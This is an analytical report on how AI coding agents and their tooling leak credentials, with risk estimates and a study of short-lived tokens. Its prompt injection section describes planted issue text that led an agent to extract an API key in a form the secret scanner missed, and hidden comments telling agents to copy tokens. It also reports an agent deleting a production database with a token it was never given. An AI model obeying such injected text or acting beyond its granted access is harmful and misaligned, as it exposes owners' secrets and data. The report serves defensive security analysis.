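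These secrets made up less than 0.1% of all the secrets GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. The company does not say how many configuration files it scanned, so its figures cannot be used to work out how often these files leak secrets. GitGuardian reports that 19.2% of the working secrets were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which typically contain a username and password.

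Official setup guides encourage users to put credentials in configuration files. GitGuardian found that the quickstart instructions for popular MCP servers show the API key in the configuration file, either as a command-line argument or as an environment value. Examples for PostgreSQL include a full connection string with the password. The agent works as soon as a user replaces the placeholder with a real key, so the user has no immediate reason to move the key elsewhere. GitGuardian did not count how many of the leaks began with a guide, but the leaks it describes match the format of the guides' examples.

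Most servers also give users little choice but to store a secret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Servers that run on the internet use OAuth more often and static credentials less often. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 30% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or API keys. This is probably because many open-source servers run on the user's machine and take their credentials from the environment.

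### Saved approvals

Secrets can also collect in the file where Claude Code saves command approvals. Claude Code asks the user before it runs an unfamiliar command. In a typical case, it proposes a database command that includes the password, and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that Claude Code then writes the exact command to a settings file in the project folder. If the user later publishes the folder, anyone can read the password.

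The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for these files in November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained 1,379 secrets, according to the Japanese news site IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that another 1,160 secrets were in older versions of files, shared settings and agents' chat transcripts that people had stored in their repositories. Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked.

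Lakera had earlier searched npm packages for the same settings file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera found 428 of the files in about 46,500 packages, and that 33 of the files (7.7%) held live credentials. That is seven times Apiiro's rate, even though Lakera counted only live credentials. The npm sample is small, and developers who publish packages may approve more commands that contain tokens.

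A settings file becomes more dangerous the longer its owner uses the agent. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved approved commands in full by default. Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent models, including Opus 5.5, so a better model alone would not fix it. According to IT Post, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic said the company was considering removing secrets from saved approvals.

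### Commits written with Claude Code

Code written with an agent's help can also expose credentials. According to GitGuardian, 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate rose from near zero in January to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, the same as for people working without the tool.

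The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly rate of 3.2% is higher than the rate in any single month. December accounted for 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so even if every earlier month had matched August's rate, the yearly average would have been only about 26 per 1,000. GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. It may have counted secrets differently in the two calculations, so "twice the baseline" is only a rough description of the year.

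GitGuardian suggests that better models helped lower the rate, because the drop coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But it also says the rate fell steadily after August, so the new model cannot have started the decline. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), hardcoded credentials made up 27.8% of the weaknesses in Java samples from several models, including the older GPT-4.1. Many such credentials are placeholders, however. A model can leak a working key only if it gets the key from a file, a prompt or a program's output.

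Larger commits could explain most of the peak. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. If every line were equally likely to contain a secret, doubling the size of human commits would raise their rate from 13 to 26 per 1,000 commits. Claude Code's August rate of 31 would then be about 1.2 times the expected rate.

It is unclear whether commit size also explains the decline, because GitGuardian contradicts itself. It says in one passage that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger, and in another that the difference had evened out by the end of the year. If the sizes did even out, size could account for much of both the rise and the fall. If Claude Code's commits were still twice as large in December, its leak rate per line was about half the human rate by then, and something else had improved.

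A third possibility is that newer developers used Claude Code more and leaked more credentials. GitGuardian reports that 54% of developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. It does not give leak rates by experience or the number of Claude Code users who were beginners, so this remains a guess. An influx of beginners alone also would not explain why the leak rate fell while Claude Code commits were growing fastest. Experienced developers may have adopted the tool later in the year, but the published data cannot show this.

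The comparison also depends on identifying the agent's commits. GitGuardian looked for a line in the commit message naming Claude as a co-author, but *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that users can change how an agent is identified in commits. Some commits counted as human therefore include undeclared AI work. This could hide part of a real difference, but it probably does not explain why the gap closed, because the human rate was about 13 per 1,000 in both August and December.

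Commit size is the best-supported of the three explanations for the peak, but none of them fully explains the fall. A better test would compare commits by the same developers with and without the agent, and count secrets per line. It would also record whether the person or the agent added each secret in commits they both worked on. GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap simply on the tool, because the developer still decides what to commit.

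GitGuardian's series ends in December 2025, and Claude Code users have since moved to newer models, so the rate of 13 per 1,000 may no longer hold. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages and found that the share of commits declaring AI help rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Even if agents and people now leak at the same rate per commit, agents' share of the leaks will have grown.

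### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can also make an agent reveal a secret. The attacker needs an agent that reads strangers' text, can reach a secret, and can send information somewhere the attacker can see. Many agents on GitHub fit this description, because projects use them to sort bug reports and review code from the public.

In a June 2026 report, Microsoft describes a weakness in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code inside a GitHub workflow. Workflows often hold API keys and other secrets in environment variables. When outsiders could trigger the agent, Anthropic's safeguards removed those secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran. The agent's separate file-reading tool lacked this protection and could still access the variables.

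In a test in its own lab, Microsoft planted instructions in the kind of text that a stranger can post on GitHub. The agent read the workflow's Anthropic API key and reproduced it in a form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. Depending on the workflow's settings, the key could have appeared in a public comment or log, or gone straight to an attacker's server. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it six days later, in version 2.1.128, by blocking the tool's access to sensitive system files.

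Microsoft began the research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories, but it does not report that anyone stole a key through this flaw. Such attempts seem to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. If attacks were spread evenly, a project that receives 10,000 items a year would see one about every 330 years.

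More than half of the hidden attacks found in the search targeted the agents that projects use to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably studied the project's workflow first. A hidden comment in an issue for Google's Gemini CLI contained instructions for the project's agent to copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might publish it. The search covered only hidden text, so it missed attacks written in plain view.

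Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing hidden comments is a simple defence for projects that run agents on public issues, though it would not stop visible instructions. It is also not enough because hostile text can come from a web page or a GitHub comment. In Chen and colleagues' sandbox tests, 237 negligent skills leaked credentials mainly when such text appeared in material they read.

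An injected instruction can also put at risk credentials that nobody meant the agent to use. As McDaniel points out in *AI Insider Threat* (2026), agents can act through any key they find in environment files, logs and command-line sessions.

Anthropic's fix closed one path to the key, but other agents still have access to untrusted text, secrets and a way to send those secrets out. Microsoft recommends that no workflow have all three. If Ana's company used an agent to answer public bug reports, for example, the agent could draft each reply for an employee to check and post. The employee would then see a stolen key before the public did, although she would still have to recognise it.

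## Estimating failures in a fleet of agents

A company that runs agents can use leak rates measured on public code, stolen data and bait keys to estimate how many of its credentials outsiders will misuse in a year. The estimate is rough because some of those rates apply poorly to agents and nobody has measured the most important rate.

### The formula

The expected number of abused credentials per year is

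A = N × c × λ × v × q

- N is the number of agents.
- c is the number of credentials per agent.
- λ (lambda) is the number of leaks per credential per year.
- v is the share of leaked credentials that work when they leak.
- q is the chance that an outsider uses a working credential before it expires or someone revokes it.

Suppose Ana's company runs 20 agents with five credentials each. If one credential in 50 leaks each year, all the leaked credentials work, and outsiders use half of them before they stop working, then A = 20 × 5 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 credential used by outsiders per year. Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in any of them makes A wrong by a factor of ten.

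In this example v is 1 because the company counted only working credentials. If the count comes from a scanner, v should be lower, because scanners also report keys that no longer work and strings that were never keys.

A credential-year is one credential existing for one year, so O orphaned credentials add O credential-years to the annual total with no working agent behind them. Arrakis found that 44% of its customers' enabled agents had not run for 180 days. At that rate, a company with 200 active agents would have about 157 idle ones. With five credentials per agent, the idle agents would add 785 credential-years to the active agents' 1,000. The two groups need separate estimates. An idle agent's λ is probably lower because it commits and prints nothing, but its q is probably higher because nobody is watching for misuse.

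The expected loss is L = A × D, where A is the expected number of abused credentials and D is the average damage per abused credential. D depends on a credential's permissions, so it is better to calculate A × D for each type of credential and add the results. A stolen model key costs the company money, while a stolen database password can lead to the loss of customer data.

### An example with 200 agents

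For agents that write public code, a count of leaks per commit can replace N × c × λ. Suppose 200 agents each make 500 public commits in a year and leak secrets at GitGuardian's rates for commits co-authored by Claude Code, which were 13 per 1,000 commits in December 2025 and 31 per 1,000 at the August peak.

| Step | At the December rate | At the August peak |
|---|---|---|
| Public commits | 100,000 | 100,000 |
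| Secrets leaked | 1,300 | 3,100 |
| Live, at 8.8% | 114 | 273 |
| Still live after six months, at 80.9% | 93 | 221 |

The three rates come from different populations. The first covers Claude Code commits on GitHub, the second covers secrets in MCP configuration files, and the third covers secrets that Truffle Security found on GitLab and Bitbucket. The table therefore illustrates the method and is not a forecast for any company.

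The last row also counts surviving keys, so the company has to multiply the 114 live keys by q to estimate A, the number abused. In the Codatus test, 60 bait keys were public for longer than a minute, and outsiders used between 32 and 42 of them. That gives a q of 53% to 70% and an A of 61 to 80. But only two of the keys received more than a validity check. Counting only those two gives an A of about 4, so the definition of "abuse" changes the estimate by a factor of up to 20. The true number of harmful uses is probably higher than 4, since a visitor can come back later.

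### Checks, duplicates and selection in the counts

The example may subtract dead keys twice, because some of the 1,300 secrets had already passed GitGuardian's validity check. If all of them had passed, 1,300 would be live and about 1,050 would still work after six months, eleven times the figure in the table. The correct number is somewhere between those two figures, but GitGuardian does not publish how many of the secrets passed the check, which is needed to calculate it.

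The formula needs v to be the share of leaked credentials that worked on the day of the leak, so checking them months later makes v too low. GitGuardian and Google matched a million leaked private keys against public records of website certificates and found that 4.5% of the keys, or about 45,000, belonged to trusted certificates. Around half of those keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. Certificates expire on a schedule and many API keys never do, so the share of working API keys should fall more slowly, but a late check would still underestimate v.

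The survival rate has the opposite bias because Truffle Security's sample left out the keys that owners revoke quickly. Leon's survival rate of 74% after a month includes those keys, and would leave 85 of the 114 still valid. GitGuardian's exclusion of repositories with extreme leak rates could also hide a malfunctioning agent that repeatedly commits the same key.

Duplicates can also inflate the estimate, about ninefold on machines like those that Shai-Hulud 2 infected. Different leak routes overlap too. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the secrets Apiiro found in saved Claude Code approvals came from 1,994 repositories. Those secrets reached GitHub in commits, as did the ones in MCP configuration files, so adding either group to a count of leaks per commit would count some leaks twice.

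### Which rates carry over to agents

The number of credentials per agent, c, is fairly easy to estimate for coding agents. The Shai-Hulud 2 machines held at least 4.8 unique secrets each on average, though a few held over 100. Most open-source MCP servers need a credential, so an agent with five servers and a model key would hold about five. The count should include every secret an agent can read, because the PocketOS agent did its damage with a token nobody had given it.

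The leak rate λ is the hardest term to estimate, and direct measurements show that it differs between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Strings resembling hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The share was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for both OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A company that applied Claude Code's rate to a fleet of Codex agents could overestimate its leaks more than sixfold.

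However, the Claude Code figure is weak. It rests on 241 pull requests, about eight of which had a match, and their median size was 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Kraishan matched patterns without testing any key, and the data end in July 2025. GitGuardian also found Claude Code above the human rate in mid-2025, but these two findings about one product don't support a general rule that agents leak more than people.

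Public code offers little evidence about agents that work inside a company. The nearest thing to a rate for private sessions comes from *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which covers 230,935 sessions with an agent framework for security testing. In 1,059 of them (0.46%), the user had pasted a credential into the prompt, often as a block copied from a .env file. At that rate, an agent that ran 500 sessions a year would receive pasted credentials in about two of them. But security testers are unusual users, and more than half of the affected sessions contained web session tokens, many from captured web traffic. A paste also exposes the secret to the model's maker and whoever keeps the logs, a smaller group than the readers of public GitHub. Counting matches instead of sessions would be very misleading, because one GitHub token accounted for 1,023 matches in three sessions.

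Compromised machines also expose secrets, which adds to λ. In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) used 12 weeks of monitoring data on 110,924 machines in 23 organizations. In a given week, 0.134% of the machines appeared in a security incident, or about 0.07 incidents per machine per year. If every incident exposed every secret on the machine, λ from this route alone would be 0.07, and 200 agents with five credentials each would suffer 70 exposures a year. That estimate is high, because many incidents expose no secrets and some turn out not to be compromises. It also covers only break-ins, so it omits secrets that agents print into their own logs, which commit scanners also miss. Chen and colleagues found that this was the most common leak in agent skills. Nobody has published a λ for private deployments that includes all the routes.

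The live share v seems to carry over reasonably well. It was 8.8% for MCP configuration files, 11% on the Shai-Hulud 2 machines, 12% on exposed GitLab servers and 15% on Docker registries. These shares apply to raw counts like the ones they came from, but are too low for a list of confirmed keys.

The same q applies to keys that agents leak on public GitHub, because thieves don't care whether a person or an agent published a key. No bait experiment has measured q for keys in private logs and saved conversations. Attackers do target programs that store agents' keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes attackers who used ARTEX against decoy servers run by Amazon. They were looking for keys stored in LiteLLM and Dify, which connect many applications to AI models. Decoys record attempts, so they cannot show how often such attacks succeed.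 Tokens that expire quickly lower q wherever they leak.

| Term | Closest evidence | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| c | At least 4.8 secrets per machine infected by Shai-Hulud 2 | Reasonable for coding agents |
| λ in public code | 13 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits | Only for the same product and period |
| λ in private deployments | Partial rates for pasted secrets and machine incidents | Unmeasured |
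| v | 8.8% to 15% of detected secrets | Reasonable for raw scanner counts |
| q | Bait keys | Good for public GitHub, unmeasured for private logs |

### Average damage

A few expensive cases account for most of the damage from stolen keys. Attackers used one API key stolen from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, to consume about $600,000 of AI credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). In Truffle Security's data, by contrast, the median AWS account with a leaked but working key spent three cents a month.

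*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a standard way to handle such uneven losses. The analyst assumes that losses follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and sets the curve from a published median and 95th percentile. The analyst then simulates many years of incidents and plots the chance that a year's losses exceed each amount.

An invented case shows why the median is a poor value for D. Suppose the median loss is $1,000 and one loss in 20 exceeds $100,000. The spread is σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8, and the mean loss is

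$1,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $50,000

The mean loss is 50 times the median, so a company that multiplied A by the median loss would underestimate its expected loss by a factor of 50. The published loss figures cover cyber incidents in general, and the paper's model leaves out credential abuse, so D for agents' credentials remains a guess.

### When many credentials fail at once

The expected number of leaks is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. Suppose a company has 1,000 credentials. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the company should expect about ten leaks a year, and a year with more than 20 would be very rare. If all 1,000 sit on one hosting platform with a 1% chance of a complete breach each year, the average is still ten, but the company would lose no credentials in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 in the other year.

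Such a breach happened at Northflank, a platform that hosts applications and databases. On 30 October 2026 it told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables and to replace every key (Bot Mutiny, *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach*, 2026). Customers had noticed strangers using their AI API keys. Northflank applied its first fix only 19 minutes after an alert, but customers still had to replace everything. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, covers Northflank and two other developer platforms that disclosed attacks at about the same time, and says that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense.

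Agent platforms concentrate credentials in the same way. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers, that exposed more than 3,000 servers and the API keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian did not report any theft. Consultants' files also concentrate credentials. In October 2025, thieves copied 28,000 repositories from the code server of Red Hat's consulting business. The repositories contained keys and passwords from about 800 organizations.

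A single leak can also expose further secrets. On 21 November 2026 the AI hosting company Together AI disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that customers' prompts had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that one of the company's coding agents had committed a credential to a public GitHub repository. An outsider used the credential to download prompt samples from a private store. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted in their own prompts, and any real credentials in the other prompts would have leaked too. In the formula this counts as one leak of one credential, but it could have exposed the secrets of many unrelated companies.

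Attackers can produce the same effect by repeating one method across many targets. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that took ten days.

Peters and Eian found that incidents cluster. The variance in the number of affected machines was about 37 times what it would have been if machines failed independently. Applying this factor to the example's 93 surviving keys would raise the standard deviation from about 10 to about 59, so a bad year could bring more than 200 surviving keys. The factor comes from ordinary computers and depends on group size, so it is only a rough guide to agents. Leaks also cluster by agent. Zhang and colleagues traced 8,118 of 25,376 possible security problems on the social network Moltbook to a single agent.

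To account for correlated failure, a company can list each platform that stores its agents' credentials, count the credentials there, and work out the harm from losing them all on the same day. The chance of a breach at any one platform is hard to estimate, but the company can still use the counts to see where a breach would do the most harm.

### Published estimates

The formula has the same structure as FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), an established method that multiplies the frequency of harmful events by the loss from each. FAIR does not supply values for either. Peters and Eian estimate the frequency by predicting incidents for each machine, and their predictions match observed rates well. However, they do not separate out incidents that involved credentials or estimate losses.

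The only published estimate found of losses from machine identities is AIR Worldwide's *The Economic Impact of Machine Identity Breaches* (2020), written with Venafi, which sold machine identity protection. It attributes $15.4 billion to $21.5 billion in yearly US losses, or 9% to 13% of all cyber losses, to poorly protected machine identities. It covers certificates and the keys used to log in to servers, but not API keys.

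Its method is also weak. Public reports rarely explain how an attacker got in, so AIR Worldwide inferred the cause from outside ratings of each company's security. It counted a breach if the company's ratings fitted one of 14 patterns. Some patterns required poor certificates, but others required better-than-average ones together with signs of infection, on the theory that attackers had hidden in encrypted traffic. Companies with better-than-average certificates account for 27% to 44% of the attributed losses. AIR Worldwide did not compare the breached companies with companies that had the same ratings and no breach. The range of 9% to 13% comes only from using a stricter and a looser cut-off for the ratings, so the real uncertainty is much wider.

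Surveys give higher frequencies. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), nine in ten organizations reported a successful identity-related breach in the past year. If breaches occurred at random, the average would be −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3 per organization. But Palo Alto Networks sells identity security, and "identity-related" can include a stolen employee password. None of these sources gives a rate per credential, so none can replace λ.

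### The measurements that would help most

A company could measure λ × q directly with canary keys. It would put one harmless key beside the real ones in each agent's environment and watch for outsiders using it. If nobody used any of 200 keys in a year, the company could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 3/200, or 1.5% per key per year, provided the leaks were independent. The test would detect leaks from stolen machines and from agents that print all their environment variables. It would miss leaks from a script that prints only the token it uses, because no script would use the canary.

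Other measurements need help from vendors and platforms:

- Companies that monitor private agents could publish the number of unique secrets leaked per credential-year, with separate figures for logs, prompts, files and commits. This would replace the largest unknown in the formula.
- Scanning companies could test keys on the day they appear and publish how many of the secrets in their totals had passed a check. In the example, that would settle an elevenfold uncertainty.
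- Researchers could plant model API keys with a small spending limit and follow them for months, to separate visitors who check a key from those who exploit it.
- Platforms could disclose how many credentials a breach exposed and how many of them outsiders then used. Northflank has not said how many customers its breach affected, and without such counts nobody can estimate the size of the next one.

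## Short-lived tokens

By giving its agents tokens that expire automatically, a company can lower q, the chance that an outsider uses a leaked credential while it still works, even if it never detects a leak. The *token lifetime* is the time from a token's issue to its automatic expiry. Short lifetimes protect well against thieves who find a token late, but much less against those who find it within minutes.

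### Issue, use, expiry and renewal

Suppose Ana's company moves the refund agent to a virtual server on AWS, where it reads archived orders from cloud storage. An administrator could save a static AWS key on the server. Instead she creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time, and assigns it to the server. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* and AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describe what happens next:

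1. The agent's software requests credentials from an internal address on the server, called the metadata service. AWS returns a key identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time.
2. The software uses the first three values in each request to AWS, and AWS checks the role's permissions every time.
3. At the expiry time, AWS stops accepting the credentials. Nobody has to revoke them.
4. AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and its software libraries fetch them automatically.

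The server never stores a permanent key, because AWS decides whether to issue credentials by identifying the server (a form of workload identity).

A program can also request a role's credentials directly and choose how long they last. The minimum is 15 minutes and the default is one hour, according to AWS. The administrator sets each role's maximum, between one and 12 hours. Some other kinds of temporary AWS credential can last 36 hours.

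Under OAuth, the agent uses a refresh token to get new access tokens. The access tokens for Ana's issue tracker last an hour, but the agent has to store a refresh token that lasts 90 days.

### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a token of lifetime T leaks at a random moment of its life. The time it has left, r, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. Suppose also that the time to first use follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so an outsider who has not yet found the token is equally likely to find it in any given minute. The chance that someone uses it within time r is 1 − e^(−r/m). Averaging over all values of r gives the chance of use before expiry:

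(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−r/m)) dr = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

A mean of 4 minutes is consistent with the results for canary keys planted on GitHub, and a mean of 5 hours is consistent with the "several hours" that Clutch Security measured on PyPI and Pastebin.

| Token lifetime | Chance of use if m = 4 minutes | Chance of use if m = 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 12 hours | 99% | 62% |
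| 60 minutes | 93% | 9.4% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 2.5% |
| 5 minutes | 43% | 0.8% |

When thieves are slow to use a stolen token, the chance that it still works is roughly T/2m, where T is the token's lifetime and m is the thieves' average delay, so halving the lifetime halves the risk. When thieves take four minutes on average, even a five-minute token still works almost half the time, and reducing the chance to 10% would require a lifetime of about 50 seconds. The minimum lifetime for AWS role credentials is 15 minutes, so the same thieves would succeed at least 74% of the time.

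The greatest benefit of short-lived tokens is that a copy found after expiry is useless. The table leaves this out because it covers only tokens that leak while they still work. Most of the leaked secrets in Leon's study still worked after a month, whereas one-hour tokens would all have expired. Expiry also makes old copies in shell histories, build outputs and saved conversations useless.

The formula depends on several assumptions that often fail:

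- The leak may not come at a random moment. If a script prints its token as soon as it receives it, the thief has the whole lifetime to use it, and the chance becomes 1 − e^(−T/m). For a five-minute token and a four-minute thief, that is 71% instead of 43%.
- Discovery may not be equally likely in every minute. Most first uses in the Codatus test came at about eight minutes. If every thief took exactly that long, a 15-minute token would fail 47% of the time and a five-minute token never would.
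- Outsiders never use some leaked tokens, as with many of the Codatus keys, so the true chance can be lower than the formula gives.
- The leak may repeat. Suppose a script publishes every new token, and thieves take five hours on average to find one. They would use about 4.4 of the 24 one-hour tokens issued each day, or about 4.8 of the 288 five-minute tokens. Shorter lifetimes would reduce only how long each stolen token works.

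The formula also assumes that the thief cannot renew the token.

### Refresh tokens and the Salesloft Drift theft

A thief who copies Ana's refresh token can use it to get new one-hour access tokens for up to 90 days. OAuth ties a refresh token to the program that received it, so the thief may also need that program's credentials, but someone who has broken into the program's servers can often get those too.

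In August 2025, thieves stole OAuth tokens on a large scale from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites and connect it to their systems, including Salesforce, where many keep customer records and support requests. Salesloft's *Trust Center* explains that an administrator connects Drift to Salesforce by opening Drift's settings, logging in to Salesforce and approving the access. Drift then holds tokens that let it work without the administrator.

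Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from several repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and stole the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. According to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The attacker also used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

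Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The first figure includes organizations that may have lost nothing, and the second leaves out any affected companies that did not disclose it.

According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline of its own case, the attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and returned on 13, 16 and 17 August. The final export took just over three minutes. Cloudflare later searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into their requests for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

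Short-lived access tokens would not have prevented this, because the attacker could have used the stolen refresh tokens to get new ones, or perhaps copied new ones from Drift's AWS environment. Even a single five-minute token would have been enough for the export, which finished less than four minutes after the last login. The companies did not report how long Drift's access tokens lasted or which token the attacker used at each login.

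On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft could do this for every customer that used OAuth, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. The first notice asked administrators to log in again, and Krebs on Security (2025) points out that it did not mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August.

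Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. The attacker took about four and a half days from first login to final export, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a two-in-three chance of interrupting the attack, provided the attacker could not also copy the new secret. Restricting which internet addresses can use a token might have helped more. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes from a known list of addresses, so Salesforce accounts that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have rejected the attacker's logins.

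### When the token is still valid

Expiry does not stop an agent from misusing its own token. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database with one request, and a five-minute token with the same permissions would have allowed it. Expiry does not stop prompt injection either, because the agent carries out the attacker's instructions while its token is valid.

Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who can keep getting new tokens. If an attacker can run programs on the refund agent's server, the metadata service will give them new credentials each time the old ones expire. AWS also warns that services that make web requests for other people, such as proxies, can expose a server's credentials. An agent that opens links found in bug reports carries a similar risk.

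An administrator who notices the theft can block the stolen credentials before they expire. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* recommends changing the role's permissions, which also affects credentials already issued, although the change can take a few minutes. She can also revoke every active session, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says this does not affect sessions that start more than about 30 seconds later. She therefore also has to remove the attacker from the server, or the attacker can request new credentials that work.

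### How npm ended long-lived publishing tokens

The package registry npm, which GitHub runs, is a large real-world test of shorter token lifetimes. Developers use tokens to publish packages there, and attackers who steal those tokens can publish malware under a trusted name.

Until autumn 2025, an npm publishing token could last forever. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new tokens with write access would last seven days by default and 90 days at most. In November, GitHub extended the 90-day limit to existing granular tokens, the newer type with adjustable permissions (*npm security update*, 2025). It revoked all tokens of the older "classic" type on 9 December. Developers who log in from their own machines now get a two-hour session (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

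A 90-day limit offers almost no protection against a thief who looks for tokens every few hours, as the table shows. It is more useful for tokens in places that outsiders rarely search. If thieves take a year on average to find a token in an old log, the formula gives an 11% chance that they use a 90-day token before it expires.

Until July 2026, some thieves could also get around a token's expiry date. Automated builds often used tokens that skipped two-factor authentication, the extra check when a person logs in. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief with such a token could create new tokens or add another maintainer to a package. The thief could therefore keep access after the stolen token expired. GitHub now requires a person to pass the two-factor check for those actions.

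The more thorough reform, called trusted publishing, removes the stored token. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. The build service issues a short-lived token for each run, and npm checks it against those settings.

Attackers can still misuse a short-lived token before it expires. Akeyless, which sells secrets management, says attackers in the Mini Shai-Hulud attack used one stolen npm token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes. A thief with a new two-hour session could have done the same if npm had not required two-factor authentication for publishing. In the May 2026 attack on the TanStack project, malicious code ran inside the project's own release workflow and used the token issued for that run. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the attackers did not steal any stored npm credentials and finished publishing in under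 seven minutes.

Tokens could also be issued to the wrong person. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm identified a trusted repository by its name until the first successful publication from it. If the owner had renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and receive valid publishing tokens. Researchers at Bloom Security found the flaw. Since October 2026, trusted publishing settings expire if nobody publishes with them within 48 hours.

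GitHub's newer reforms limit what a token can do without a person. Under staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, an automated build can submit a new version, but a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication. GitHub also offers tokens that can submit versions for approval but can't publish them directly, though these tokens can still change a package in other ways, such as deprecating a version (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026). In January 2027, GitHub plans to stop tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing directly. This would have blocked the Mini Shai-Hulud method, provided the maintainers did not approve the malicious versions.

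The npm record does not show how much the shorter token lifetimes helped by themselves, because several reforms overlapped and GitHub's 2026 review of its measures gives no count of stolen tokens before and after. The 2026 attacks show that publishing malware takes minutes, so a lifetime of hours or days cannot stop a thief who is ready to act.

### The costs of frequent renewal

Shorter-lived tokens need more renewals, and each renewal can fail. If one renewal in 100,000 fails, a company running 200 agents around the clock would see about 18 failures a year with one-hour tokens and about 70 with 15-minute tokens. A server whose clock is wrong can also treat valid credentials as expired. AWS advises renewing credentials five minutes before they expire, which leaves time to retry.

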